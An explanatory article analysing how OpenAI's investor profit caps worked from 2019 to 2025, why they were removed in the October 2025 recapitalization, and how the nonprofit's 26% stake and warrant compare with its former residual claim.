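# The removal of OpenAI's investor profit caps in the 2025 recapitalization

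## How the profit caps worked from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 added a business that the nonprofit controlled. Until October 2025, investors and employees could take profits out of that business only up to a limit they had agreed in advance, known as a profit cap. Any profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

The caps ended on 28 October 2025 in a recapitalization. Holders exchanged all their interests in the old business for ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. (The directors of a public benefit corporation, or PBC, must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit.) The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., now the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on the profits above the caps and received 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold. How much it gave up depends on how high the caps were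 and how they worked. The usual summary, that investors could make 100 times their money and humanity got the rest, is wrong on some important points.

### Why a nonprofit took on investors

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders expected donations to fund the mission. Backers pledged $1 billion, but only about $130 million arrived, according to *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* (The Economist, November 2023). Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former OpenAI employees, academics and nonprofits that opposed the later restructuring, puts the amount at $130.5 million.

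Meanwhile, costs rose very fast. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. OpenAI gave this figure in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, its letter of 15 May 2025 to California's attorney general. Altman later recalled a remark from the time that not enough would happen if OpenAI were a nonprofit, and too much would happen if it were a for-profit. OpenAI needed what he called a "strange intermediate".

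The intermediate entity was a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that the partnership was formed on 19 September 2018. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, learned of the "capped profit" design over dinner with Altman that year and later testified that he had never seen anything like it. The public learned of it in March 2019. In January 2023 the partnership became a limited liability company, and the caps carried over.

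### Control, and a claim on the profits

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit controlled the capped-profit company and also had a claim on its profits. These are separate rights, though accounts of OpenAI often conflate them. A charity can control a business whose outside investors take nearly all the profit, or be entitled to most of the profit from a business that someone else controls.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. In the announcement *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) explained that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, ahead of their own returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors and employees.

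No investor could insist on a payout. OpenAI warned investors in writing that it was under no obligation to make a profit and could put all of its cash flow back into research. The cap therefore limited how much an investor could receive, without guaranteeing a minimum or a payment date.

The board could spend any profit on research or distribute it. Distributed profit would go to the holders of capped interests until all of them had received the maximum, and any further distributions would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's right to what remains is called the residual claim. If the company pays out D in total and the caps add up to C, the residual is D minus C when D is larger than C, and zero otherwise.

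In a talk for Stanford's entrepreneurship program, STVP (*Corporate Structure for AI Companies*, 2024), an OpenAI speaker compared the company's equity to a bond, which is gone once it has paid out. The speaker said OpenAI therefore had "a finite obligation to its investors", while an ordinary company has an infinite one. The comparison is right that the obligation was limited, but a bond normally has a repayment date and a fixed sum. OpenAI's caps had no date, and from 2025 at least some of them were due to grow.

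The nonprofit also held a capped stake, which it received in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred to the new company. According to OpenAI's letter to California, the stake matched the assets' fair market value in an independent valuation. The nonprofit held this stake in addition to its residual claim.

The size of the stake became public in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charity. (The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).) David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, explained the terms of OpenAI's 2023 agreement with its investors. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) gives the fullest account of his testimony. The agreement valued the nonprofit's contribution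 of intellectual property at $60.8 million and allotted it up to 100 times that amount, or $6.08 billion. All the capped claims totaled $275 billion. Before the trial, the columnist Matt Levine had put the total at about $272 billion, a figure Zvi cites in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

The nonprofit's $6.08 billion is 2.2% of $275 billion. This is probably where the "2%" in press reports from 2023 comes from. Fox Business' *OpenAI investors consider suing board after Altman's ouster*, relying on Reuters and Semafor, gave the ownership of the for-profit arm as 49% for Microsoft, 49% for other investors and employees, and 2% for the nonprofit. (The other two numbers do not fit the trial figures. Microsoft's capped claim was about a third of the total, so the 49% must have measured something else.)

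The 2% figure is a badly misleading measure of the nonprofit's share of OpenAI because it leaves out the residual claim. With the caps at their 2023 level, the nonprofit would have received $6.08 billion if total payouts reached $275 billion, and about $731 billion, or 73%, if they reached $1 trillion. Nearly all the value of its position lay in outcomes where OpenAI became enormously profitable.

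### The 100x figure and the caps that followed

OpenAI stated in 2019 that it negotiated the profit cap with each limited partner, meaning each investor or employee who held an interest. The cap was 100 times the investment for the first round of investors, whose risk was greatest, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Many descriptions of OpenAI, including The Economist's article, mention a single cap of 100 times the investment.

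In its March 2019 report on the announcement, TechCrunch illustrated the cap for those first investors with a $10 million investment. The cap would take effect only after that investment had returned $1 billion. If this were the only capped interest and the company eventually paid out $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion.

The multiples fell for later investments. In 2021 Altman said that the cap was in "single digits", apparently referring to new investments. No schedule of the later caps became public, and for years his remark was almost the only information about them. A figure for the largest investor's cap later came out in the Musk trial.

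### Microsoft's $92 billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed $13 billion in all by early 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, told the company's board in a January 2023 memo on the deal that Microsoft's "target redemption amount" was $92 billion, about 7.1 times the money invested. That is consistent with Altman's remark about single digits, but 7.1 is an average over several investments, and the 2019 money may well have carried a higher multiple than the rest.

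Reporters at the trial described this figure differently. Luciano-Adams calls it an expected overall return, GeekWire and The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* call it a projection, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a target. None of these terms implies a cap, but the figure must have worked as one. In Schizer's account of the agreement, the nonprofit was to receive whatever remained after all the target redemption amounts had been paid, which makes sense only if each holder stopped collecting at that point. GeekWire also notes that the 2025 deal removed "the caps on Microsoft's returns".

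The $92 billion was most likely both the maximum Microsoft could receive and its planners' goal, but Microsoft was never promised that amount. When Musk's lawyer remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the lawyer should also write down "zero" or "negative".

According to a footnote in the memo, the $92 billion was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, and Luciano-Adams reports that it was also to be adjusted for inflation. In November 2023, The Economist had described the same increase as a rule change affecting investors' caps in general. Leaving inflation aside and assuming no payouts in the meantime, $92 billion growing at 20% a year doubles in just under four years and reaches about $229 billion after five years and about $570 billion after ten.

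Investors had an understandable reason to want their caps to rise by 20% a year. A fixed cap with no due date loses value with every year of delay, and OpenAI could delay as long as it liked. With the annual increase, waiting would cost a capped investor little or nothing, provided the profits eventually came. The nonprofit would bear the cost, because every dollar added to a cap would come out of its residual claim. Schizer made this point in court.

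If the increase applied to all $275 billion of capped claims, the total would grow by $55 billion in the first year. Unless the company paid out at least that much, it would have more left to pay before the residual began. After ten years without payouts, the caps would total about $1.7 trillion. Payouts of $1 trillion would then leave the nonprofit no residual, whereas at the 2023 level they would have given it 73%.

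### What the caps were for, and whether they would have bound

OpenAI's stated purpose in 2019 was "to ensure that most of the value" it created, if it succeeded, would benefit everyone. It expected to generate "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe to investors and employees. In an interview quoted in Not For Private Gain, Altman said that a company that built AGI might capture an almost unimaginable share of all future wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have." The caps were meant for that extreme case. If OpenAI were only a very good investment, its backers would keep nearly everything and the residual claim would be worth nothing.

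In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) listed the caps among the provisions that kept OpenAI on its mission. He said that "binding legal commitments" capped the profit of investors and employees, and that the nonprofit kept "all residual value for the benefit of humanity." This described the structure accurately but didn't mention that the caps would grow. Microsoft's board had received the memo with the 20% footnote in January 2023, about four months before Altman's hearing in May.

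Some observers doubted from the start that the caps would ever matter. In 2019, TechCrunch reported worries that the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have served many of the same goals. Musk made a similar point on the witness stand. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of earlier testimony that a for-profit arm was acceptable so long as investors' profits were capped, and Musk answered that it depended on how high the cap was. Musk was suing OpenAI and running a competitor, but he was right on this point, because a cap that profits never reach has no effect on who gets them.

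The best evidence that the caps mattered is how investors behaved. *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, from the AI newsletter Obsolete, argues that investors would hardly have pushed to eliminate the caps unless they thought OpenAI might exceed them. This inference is not certain, because OpenAI put more weight on the unfamiliarity of the structure when it explained the change in 2025. But OpenAI's valuation also supports the inference. By the time of the trial it was $852 billion, and buyers at that price must have expected lifetime profits well beyond $275 billion.

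If the caps are held at their 2023 level, the nonprofit's residual claim looks very valuable, but the 20% annual increase makes its value much harder to judge. If every cap had grown at that rate and OpenAI had paid nothing out, the total would have passed $852 billion in a little over six years, though OpenAI's own value might have grown even faster. The nonprofit would have done best if huge profits arrived early and the board distributed them promptly, but the 2019 structure left the board free to delay distributions.

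### Terms that OpenAI never published

OpenAI published the 100x multiple for its first round and the general rule that returns above the caps went to the nonprofit, but it did not publish the individual caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objected in November 2025, after the caps were removed, that their details were still undisclosed and that outsiders could not fully assess the exchange without them.

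The trial revealed part of how the $275 billion would be divided. Subtracting Microsoft's $92 billion and the nonprofit's $6.08 billion leaves about $177 billion for other holders, and the split among them is not public. That remainder is surprisingly large, given that a Microsoft executive acknowledged in court that the company had at one point supplied 98% of the capital in the for-profit entity. Early investors with caps of up to 100 times their investment would account for some of it. Employees' interests may also account for some, but OpenAI never explained how their caps worked.

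Several other terms would considerably change the value of the residual claim. It is unclear whether the 20% increase covered every holder, including the nonprofit's own capped stake, and whether it applied to the whole cap or only to the part still unpaid. The order in which capped holders would have been paid is also unknown. The $275 billion comes from the 2023 agreement, so it does not include whatever OpenAI promised later investors.

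## Why OpenAI wanted the caps removed and how critics answered

By September 2024, new investors were bargaining over the profit caps. Reuters' *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) reported that the valuation in OpenAI's next funding round depended on removing them. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to renegotiate it, "likely at a lower number". The round closed in October, raising $6.6 billion. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not changed its structure within two years. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* adds that OpenAI would owe 9% interest.

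On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) published a plan, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. The capped-profit company would become a PBC with ordinary shares and would run the business itself. The nonprofit would receive some of the shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI described the caps when recounting its history but did not say what would happen to them. Fortune (2024) concluded that any limit on investors' returns was likely to change.

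After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI (2025) announced a revised plan on 5 May 2025 in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*. The nonprofit would keep control after all, but OpenAI would remove the profit caps. In an accompanying letter, Altman told employees that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock."

### Capital and the investors' conditions

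OpenAI's main argument was that it needed far more money than it could raise by selling capped interests. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion. By May 2025 Altman was writing of hundreds of billions, and perhaps eventually trillions. In a court filing that April, OpenAI said that its significant competitors could all offer conventional equity, while interests in the capped-profit company were "less familiar". In a letter to California's attorney general on 15 May, it wrote that many potential investors in recent rounds had declined because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it.

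*Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), published by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, describes a conditional commitment of up to $40 billion, some of it from co-investors, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April 2025. In December it would get up to $30 billion more if it had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", but only $10 billion more if it had not, so $20 billion depended on the change. A waterfall sets the order in which a company pays its holders and how much each receives. The deadline could slip to early 2026 in some circumstances. SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, two months after the recapitalization, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

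SoftBank's condition covered payouts but not control. When OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in charge, SoftBank's finance chief said that from the company's perspective "nothing has really changed". The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025). SoftBank, at least, seems to have cared much more about the caps than about who appointed the directors.

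Lovely doubts OpenAI's claim that the structure drove investors away, because Bloomberg had reported that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Reuters had also found strong demand. I don't think these reports contradict OpenAI, though, because investors were competing for a deal that came with a promise to change the structure. Their demand for that deal is weak evidence of what they would have paid for interests that stayed capped.

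Zvi raises a harder problem. He accepts that new money might have to come in without a cap. But Microsoft and other earlier investors had already paid for capped interests, so the need for new capital does not explain why OpenAI lifted their caps too. He also doubts that anyone would have demanded a refund. The investors in question had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion, and by October 2025 OpenAI was worth $500 billion. (That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since buyers at $500 billion probably expected the caps to go.)

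OpenAI did not answer the point about earlier investors in any of its announcements. Its best answer is probably that a single kind of share is simpler to value and to list on a stock exchange. But SoftBank was entitled to preferred shares until OpenAI went public, with a right to recover its investment ahead of ordinary shareholders, so investors evidently accept unusual terms that favor them. OpenAI may also have needed the earlier investors' consent. In May it was still discussing the details with Microsoft, which had little reason to accept a plan that capped only its own returns.

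OpenAI had also agreed to the conditions it later cited as a reason for the change. In an open letter to the two attorneys general in April 2025, Not For Private Gain asked whether the nonprofit's board had formally approved a funding round on such terms and, if so, what information it had at the time.

### Staff

OpenAI made much the same argument about recruitment. Rivals could offer researchers ordinary shares, while OpenAI could offer only a capped share of profits. Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, defended the general point in a podcast debate, *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025). He said that people who could work for a large technology company or another promising start-up expect equity that could become very valuable, and that a company has to match that.

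The public evidence on this is thin. Capped interests were already worth a lot to employees. A former employee told Lovely that staff had "millions of dollars on the line" in a planned sale of their holdings in November 2023. OpenAI's letter to California quoted former employees who had called the 2019 structure "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". They were praising the charity's control of the business, not the caps, so the quotation doesn't refute OpenAI's argument, but it does suggest that the unusual structure attracted some recruits as well as putting others off. Because OpenAI never explained how employees' caps worked, outsiders can't tell whether someone hired in 2025 was ever likely to reach one.

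### Whether competing better serves the charity

The April letter from Not For Private Gain contains the fullest reply to both arguments. In *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, Goldman (2025) counted more than 30 experts among the signatories, nine of them former OpenAI employees. The letter lists ten former employees, including Page Hedley, who helped write it. The Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed.

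Most of the letter is about nonprofit control, which OpenAI still planned to end at that point. The group had only press reports as sources on the caps. It warned that removing the caps might be a "massive reallocation of wealth" from humanity at large to the new company's shareholders.

Not For Private Gain treated the need for capital and the need for staff as a single argument about competitive advantage. It answered that a charity may make a change only if the change serves its charitable purpose, not merely because it would compete better. OpenAI's Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve it, and commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Strengthening OpenAI therefore serves the purpose only if the world is better off with OpenAI ahead. The group doubted this, citing reports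 of hurried safety testing and a broken promise of computing power for safety research. In its view, OpenAI's duty to the public set it apart from its rivals, and the plan would have removed that duty.

This reply became somewhat weaker in May, when OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control. It still applies to the caps, because they were one of the reasons to prefer that OpenAI win rather than anyone else. Under the 2019 structure, a charity would have received most of the profits if they were large enough. Weiss made the case for OpenAI in the debate with Hedley, arguing that society might also gain if better terms for investors and staff let OpenAI build AGI in a way it otherwise could not.

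The group also asked the attorneys general to find out whether OpenAI would lift the caps for past investors and what the nonprofit would get in return. It wanted them to request "all internal analyses about the expected value of profits above the cap." The group was right to seek these, because a board can't judge an offer for those profits without some estimate of their value, and OpenAI's public explanations contained none.

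### One dominant company or many

Altman's letter of 5 May added a new argument. The capped-profit structure, he wrote, "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world of many great AGI companies. He did not elaborate, but presumably he meant that competition now made it unlikely that one group of investors would end up with most of the world's wealth. The argument has some merit, since a cap on OpenAI alone does not limit the returns of investors in Google or xAI.

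But if strong competition holds OpenAI's profits down, payouts never reach the caps, and investors lose nothing by keeping them. The caps determine who gets most of the money, though, if OpenAI pulls far ahead. On the podcast hosted by Frazier and colleagues, Hedley, like Obsolete, took investors' dislike of the cap as a sign that it was a meaningful limit.

The value of the nonprofit's residual claim can depend heavily on an unlikely outcome, as an invented example shows. Assume the capped claims stay at their 2023 total of $275 billion, with no annual increase. There is a 90% chance that competition holds OpenAI's lifetime payouts to $200 billion, and a 10% chance that OpenAI wins outright and pays out $3 trillion. The residual claim is worth nothing in the first case and $2.725 trillion in the second. Its average value is about $272 billion, or 57% of the average payout, even though the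 caps limit investors' payouts only in the second case. If tougher competition cuts the chance of winning to 5%, the average value falls to about $136 billion. On these numbers, Altman's argument is a reason for the nonprofit to accept a lower price for its claim, but not to treat the claim as worthless.

It is also hard to reconcile with the warning OpenAI's lawyers gave California ten days later, that there was a serious risk of AGI being "consolidated in the hands of a few powerful individuals and entities". They were referring to OpenAI's rivals, but if a rival could come to dominate, OpenAI could too.

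A cap can put investors off even if profits will probably never reach it, which is a better defense for OpenAI than the one Altman gave. Weiss explained that most start-up investments fail, so investors rely on outsized profits from the few that succeed. A cap limits those profits. Capped interests are also hard to price when the caps vary between holders, grow every year and have no payment date. The best evidence that these problems mattered in practice is the Reuters report, whose sources expected a lower valuation if the restructuring failed.

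Part of the lower price presumably reflected the difficulty of understanding an unusual investment, and removing that difficulty could benefit everyone, including the nonprofit. The rest reflected the value of the profits above the caps, which belonged to the nonprofit. New investors who pay more for uncapped shares are partly paying for something the nonprofit has given up, but their money goes to the company. Reuters' reporting doesn't include enough information to tell how large each part was, and so how far the lower price justifies removing the caps.

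Commentators disagree about whether earlier investors gave up anything for the same benefit. Zvi says they gave nothing in exchange. *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, a more favorable account, says the investors, especially Microsoft, took "a significant hit on current profits", and describes OpenAI as trading its future upside for the ability to take more investment.

Hedley and Weiss disagreed about whether the nonprofit had to lose if investors gained. Hedley asked why investors would want the change if it raised the nonprofit's expected wealth. Weiss denied that the two sides' interests were zero-sum, and a reader commenting on Zvi's article made a similar point, that the nonprofit might end up with a smaller share of a more valuable company. This answers Hedley's question, because both sides can gain if the company's value grows enough, but it may have to grow a great deal. If the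 nonprofit's expected share fell from a half to a quarter, OpenAI's expected profits would have to double for the nonprofit to break even.

### Money the nonprofit could use sooner

Finally, OpenAI argued that the exchange would help the nonprofit. In its letter to California, it promised "more immediate access to capital and other resources" and said that the nonprofit could become the best-resourced charity in history. The residual claim might not pay out for decades, if at all, while shares are much easier to turn into cash. Before OpenAI published its plan, Transformer described reports that the nonprofit would fund its work by selling shares or borrowing against them.

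I find this the most convincing of OpenAI's arguments. Not For Private Gain replied that the exchange would not create the nonprofit's wealth, since the shares would only replace an interest it already owned. It also pointed out that the nonprofit was free to make grants and had made some. Both points are correct, but neither deals with the delay. A better reply might be that a need for cash justifies exchanging only part of the claim. OpenAI did not explain why the nonprofit had to exchange all of it, although the warrant the nonprofit later received restores some of the upside.

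Hedley rejected the whole approach. Alan Rozenshtein, one of the podcast's hosts, asked why a nonprofit with, say, a trillion dollars could not pursue its mission better without an AI company to run. Hedley answered that donors gave to OpenAI so that it could influence how AGI was built, and that donors who wanted a share of AI profits for charity had far more direct ways of getting one. Hedley said a charity that protects a patch of rainforest does not advance its mission by selling the land to a lumber company, even at a fair price.

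### Why the critics put control first

This view also explains how Not For Private Gain reacted to the announcement of 5 May. Its April letter had included a table of six safeguards, which listed the survival of the caps as "Rumored no". A follow-up later in May changed the entry to "No" and said very little else about the caps. It acknowledged that abandoning them would transfer potentially extraordinary wealth from the public to investors, and said it did not mean to minimize this, but it considered a legally enforceable duty to the mission more important.

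The group worried that a nonprofit could appoint a PBC's directors and still be unable to make them put the mission first, since by default they must also weigh shareholders' interests. Only shareholders can sue them for neglecting the mission. The attorneys general could hold the nonprofit's board to its duties, but that would achieve little if the board had too little power over the company. So the group asked the attorneys general to require OpenAI to write the priority of the mission into the new company's certificate of incorporation, and did not ask again for the caps. This was reasonable if only one of the two could be saved, but it probably left the caps with fewer defenders while the terms could still change.

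A coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups focused more on the money. On 9 April 2025, it petitioned the state's attorney general to halt the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets properly valued and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI. Goldman reports that the coalition focused on whether the nonprofit would get fair market value for what it gave up.

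OpenAI answered this petition in a letter of 15 May. It said that the coalition had misunderstood the plan, since the nonprofit would keep control and was neither selling nor converting itself. It also said that it had not diverted any charitable assets and saw no basis for a valuation that assumed a change of control. Lovely objects that the petition accurately described the plan as it stood in April, before OpenAI revised it.

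The same letter was more useful to the critics than OpenAI probably intended, because it described the nonprofit's charitable assets as "principally, its capped and residual equity stakes". If the residual claim was a charitable asset, the nonprofit could not simply let it disappear with the old structure. As Transformer had explained, anyone who acquires a charity's assets for private gain has to pay full market value. The letter promised the nonprofit "a substantial equity stake" in return, but it did not give the size of the stake or the value of the residual claim.

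## What the nonprofit received in place of the capped structure

In January 2025, press reports put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. In September, Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the stake would exceed $100 billion. When the recapitalization closed on 28 October, the nonprofit received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at a company valuation of $500 billion.

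### Ordinary shares for everyone

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the rest of the equity went to Microsoft (roughly 27%) and to current and former employees and other investors (47%). They and the nonprofit now hold the same type of stock, which gains or loses value in proportion, so the nonprofit is no longer paid last. It is entitled to 26 cents of every dollar paid to shareholders, starting with the first, and that amount holds until OpenAI issues more shares.

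Fortune put Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion. Microsoft's old claim was capped at $92 billion, or about $110 billion after one annual increase of 20%, so its new shares were already worth more than the old limit and could keep rising in value. But the shares were part of a wider deal in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

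### The warrant

The nonprofit also received a warrant that, according to OpenAI, will give it "significant additional equity" if "OpenAI Group's share price increases greater than tenfold after 15 years".

The tenfold rise is measured at the end of the 15 years. OpenAI says the number of shares depends on how far the price exceeds a set level "at expiration (15 years)", which would be October 2040 if the period began at closing. If the price rose twelvefold by 2035 but fell to eight times its starting level by 2040, the nonprofit would receive nothing from the warrant. Not For Private Gain instead describes the trigger as a tenfold rise within 15 years. OpenAI's explanation is the better evidence, but the company has not published the warrant itself.

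A tenfold rise over 15 years is 16.6% a year. Starting from $500 billion, it would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same, and more if OpenAI issued new ones, because the condition applies to the share price. OpenAI has not explained why it chose this threshold, but it may have based it on the old caps. If all $275 billion of the 2023 caps had grown by 20% a year for 15 years without payouts, they would have reached about $4.2 trillion, so the warrant starts to pay out at roughly the level where the residual claim might have.

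OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers. An estimate of its value emerged only in December 2026, from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, presumably the warrant.

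This value allows a rough estimate of the number of shares, assuming that the warrant is an ordinary option to buy shares in 15 years at ten times their price at the end of 2025, and that interest rates are 4%. Under the standard Black-Scholes option-pricing formula, an option on one share would be worth about 21% of the share's price if the price typically moves by 40% a year, and about 51% if it moves by 60%. The warrant's $26.8 billion value would then correspond to between 10% and 25% of OpenAI's shares. If the price rose twentyfold, half the value of those shares would go toward the purchase price, and the nonprofit's holding would rise from 26% to between 30% and 34%, ignoring other new shares. The real contract may have quite different terms, but a warrant worth $26.8 billion is very unlikely to give the nonprofit most of the company.

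### When the old claim would have paid more

A simple model shows when each arrangement is worth more to the nonprofit. Let V be everything OpenAI will ever pay its holders and C the total of the caps, both in present value (what future payments are worth today). The model leaves out the nonprofit's own small capped stake. The old residual claim pays max(0, V − C), and the new holding pays 0.26V plus the warrant. Without the warrant, the old claim is worth more when V − C > 0.26V, or V > C/0.74.

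The total of the caps in October 2025 is not public, so the table uses two values for C: the 2023 total of $275 billion and an invented total of $1 trillion.

| Total value V | Old claim if C = $275 billion | Old claim if C = $1 trillion (invented) | New 26% stake, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $225 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $800 billion | $525 billion | $0 | $208 billion |
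| $1.35 trillion | $1.08 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With caps of $1 trillion, the break-even is about $1.35 trillion. With the 2023 caps, it is $372 billion, well below OpenAI's valuation at the time of the exchange.

The warrant could hardly make up the difference in the largest outcomes. If V is $5 trillion and C is $1 trillion, the old claim would give the nonprofit 80% of the total. To raise a 26% holding to 80%, OpenAI would have to give the nonprofit 2.7 new shares for every existing share.

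V is the amount OpenAI eventually pays out, which nobody knows in advance, while a valuation is closer to an average of the possible amounts. Suppose C is $1 trillion and OpenAI has a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion and a 90% chance of paying out $333 billion, for an average of $800 billion. If OpenAI were certain to pay out $800 billion, the old claim would be worth nothing, but in this example it is worth $400 billion on average, compared with $208 billion for the new stake.

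### Delay and new investors

Delay, by contrast, raises the break-even. If a hypothetical C of $1 trillion grows by 20% a year for ten years with no payouts, it reaches $6.19 trillion in year ten, and the break-even that year is about $8.4 trillion. Discounted to the present at 10% a year, that break-even is about $3.2 trillion, more than twice the $1.35 trillion that applies without delay. At a discount rate of 20%, the delay would make no difference, because the discounting would exactly offset the caps' growth.

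Some delay was very likely, because OpenAI does not expect positive cash flow until 2030, according to *An Eye on OpenAI*, an analysis for the financial data firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). Five years of 20% annual growth would have raised the 2023 caps from $275 billion to $684 billion and the break-even to about $925 billion in 2030 dollars.

OpenAI also kept selling shares, which reduces the nonprofit's percentage. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published in February, announced a funding round that valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. OpenAI closed the round on 31 March with $122 billion in commitments, at a valuation of $852 billion including that money (OpenAI, 2026). If the nonprofit started with 26% and nothing else changed, the round left it with about 22.3%.

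This dilution did not in itself make the nonprofit poorer. Its stake was worth about $190 billion both before the investment (26% of $730 billion) and after it (22.3% of $852 billion), because the investors' cash added to the company's value. Shareholders lose from dilution when a company sells shares too cheaply, or gives them to staff without getting enough work in return.

Under the old terms, new capped investors could have hurt the nonprofit much more. Microsoft's cap averaged about seven times its investment. At that multiple, $122 billion of new money would have added roughly $870 billion to the caps, all payable before the nonprofit's residual claim. Later investors might have accepted a lower multiple, but even a cap of three times the investment would have added $366 billion. This is a strong point in favor of the exchange that critics tend to leave out of their estimates, but it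 doesn't explain why earlier investors' caps had to be removed.

### A surer holding against a larger possible one

When the exchange closed, OpenAI repeated its argument that the nonprofit would get money sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He announced that the nonprofit would initially commit $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and make the most of its benefits.

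The nonprofit has been slow to turn its shares into grants. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that much of its wealth exists only on paper. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That is about 0.025% of the $167 billion it held at the end of the year, although the recapitalization closed only in late October. Giving picked up in 2026, and by early December the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million.

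OpenAI also describes the nonprofit as positioned to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success." At closing, Microsoft held slightly more shares than the nonprofit, so the description depended on the nonprofit's warrant or on Microsoft's stake shrinking. Being the largest single beneficiary is also a low standard, since the nonprofit's residual claim under the capped structure could have paid more than everyone else's interests combined.

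Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the exchange potentially the largest theft in human history, though he allowed that the collapse of the Soviet Union might have involved a larger one. He estimated the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case for over $500 billion was plausible, but left the full calculation to others. He reasoned mainly that most of the money OpenAI might make would come in scenarios where its profits exceed $1 trillion.

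The lower estimate, a loss of $250 billion, is possible but requires strong assumptions. At a valuation of $500 billion, it implies that the residual claim had been worth $380 billion, or 76% of the company. That could be true if most of OpenAI's value came from a small chance of enormous success and the caps stayed fairly low. The higher estimate cannot be right at that valuation, because everyone else's shares were worth only $370 billion. It would require a valuation nearer to $1 trillion, the figure then under discussion for a stock market listing. Zvi at first thought the $500 billion excluded the nonprofit's share, and his higher estimate may partly reflect that error, which he later corrected.

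The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Zvi quotes, gave a wider range of "tens or hundreds of billions", which is easier to defend. "Theft" is also more a moral charge than a legal one here, since the nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously and neither attorney general opposed them. The complaint is that the directors accepted far too little.

The critics' case is strongest for the outcomes the caps were designed for. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once said that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world. Garrison Lovely, also quoted by Zvi, used assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek to value an OpenAI that had built AGI at $30.9 trillion. With caps totaling $275 billion, the nonprofit would have received about 99% of that. Its 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. Zvi calls the calculation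 "deeply silly", and it doesn't indicate what OpenAI is worth today, but it shows how much the nonprofit gave up in the most extreme case.

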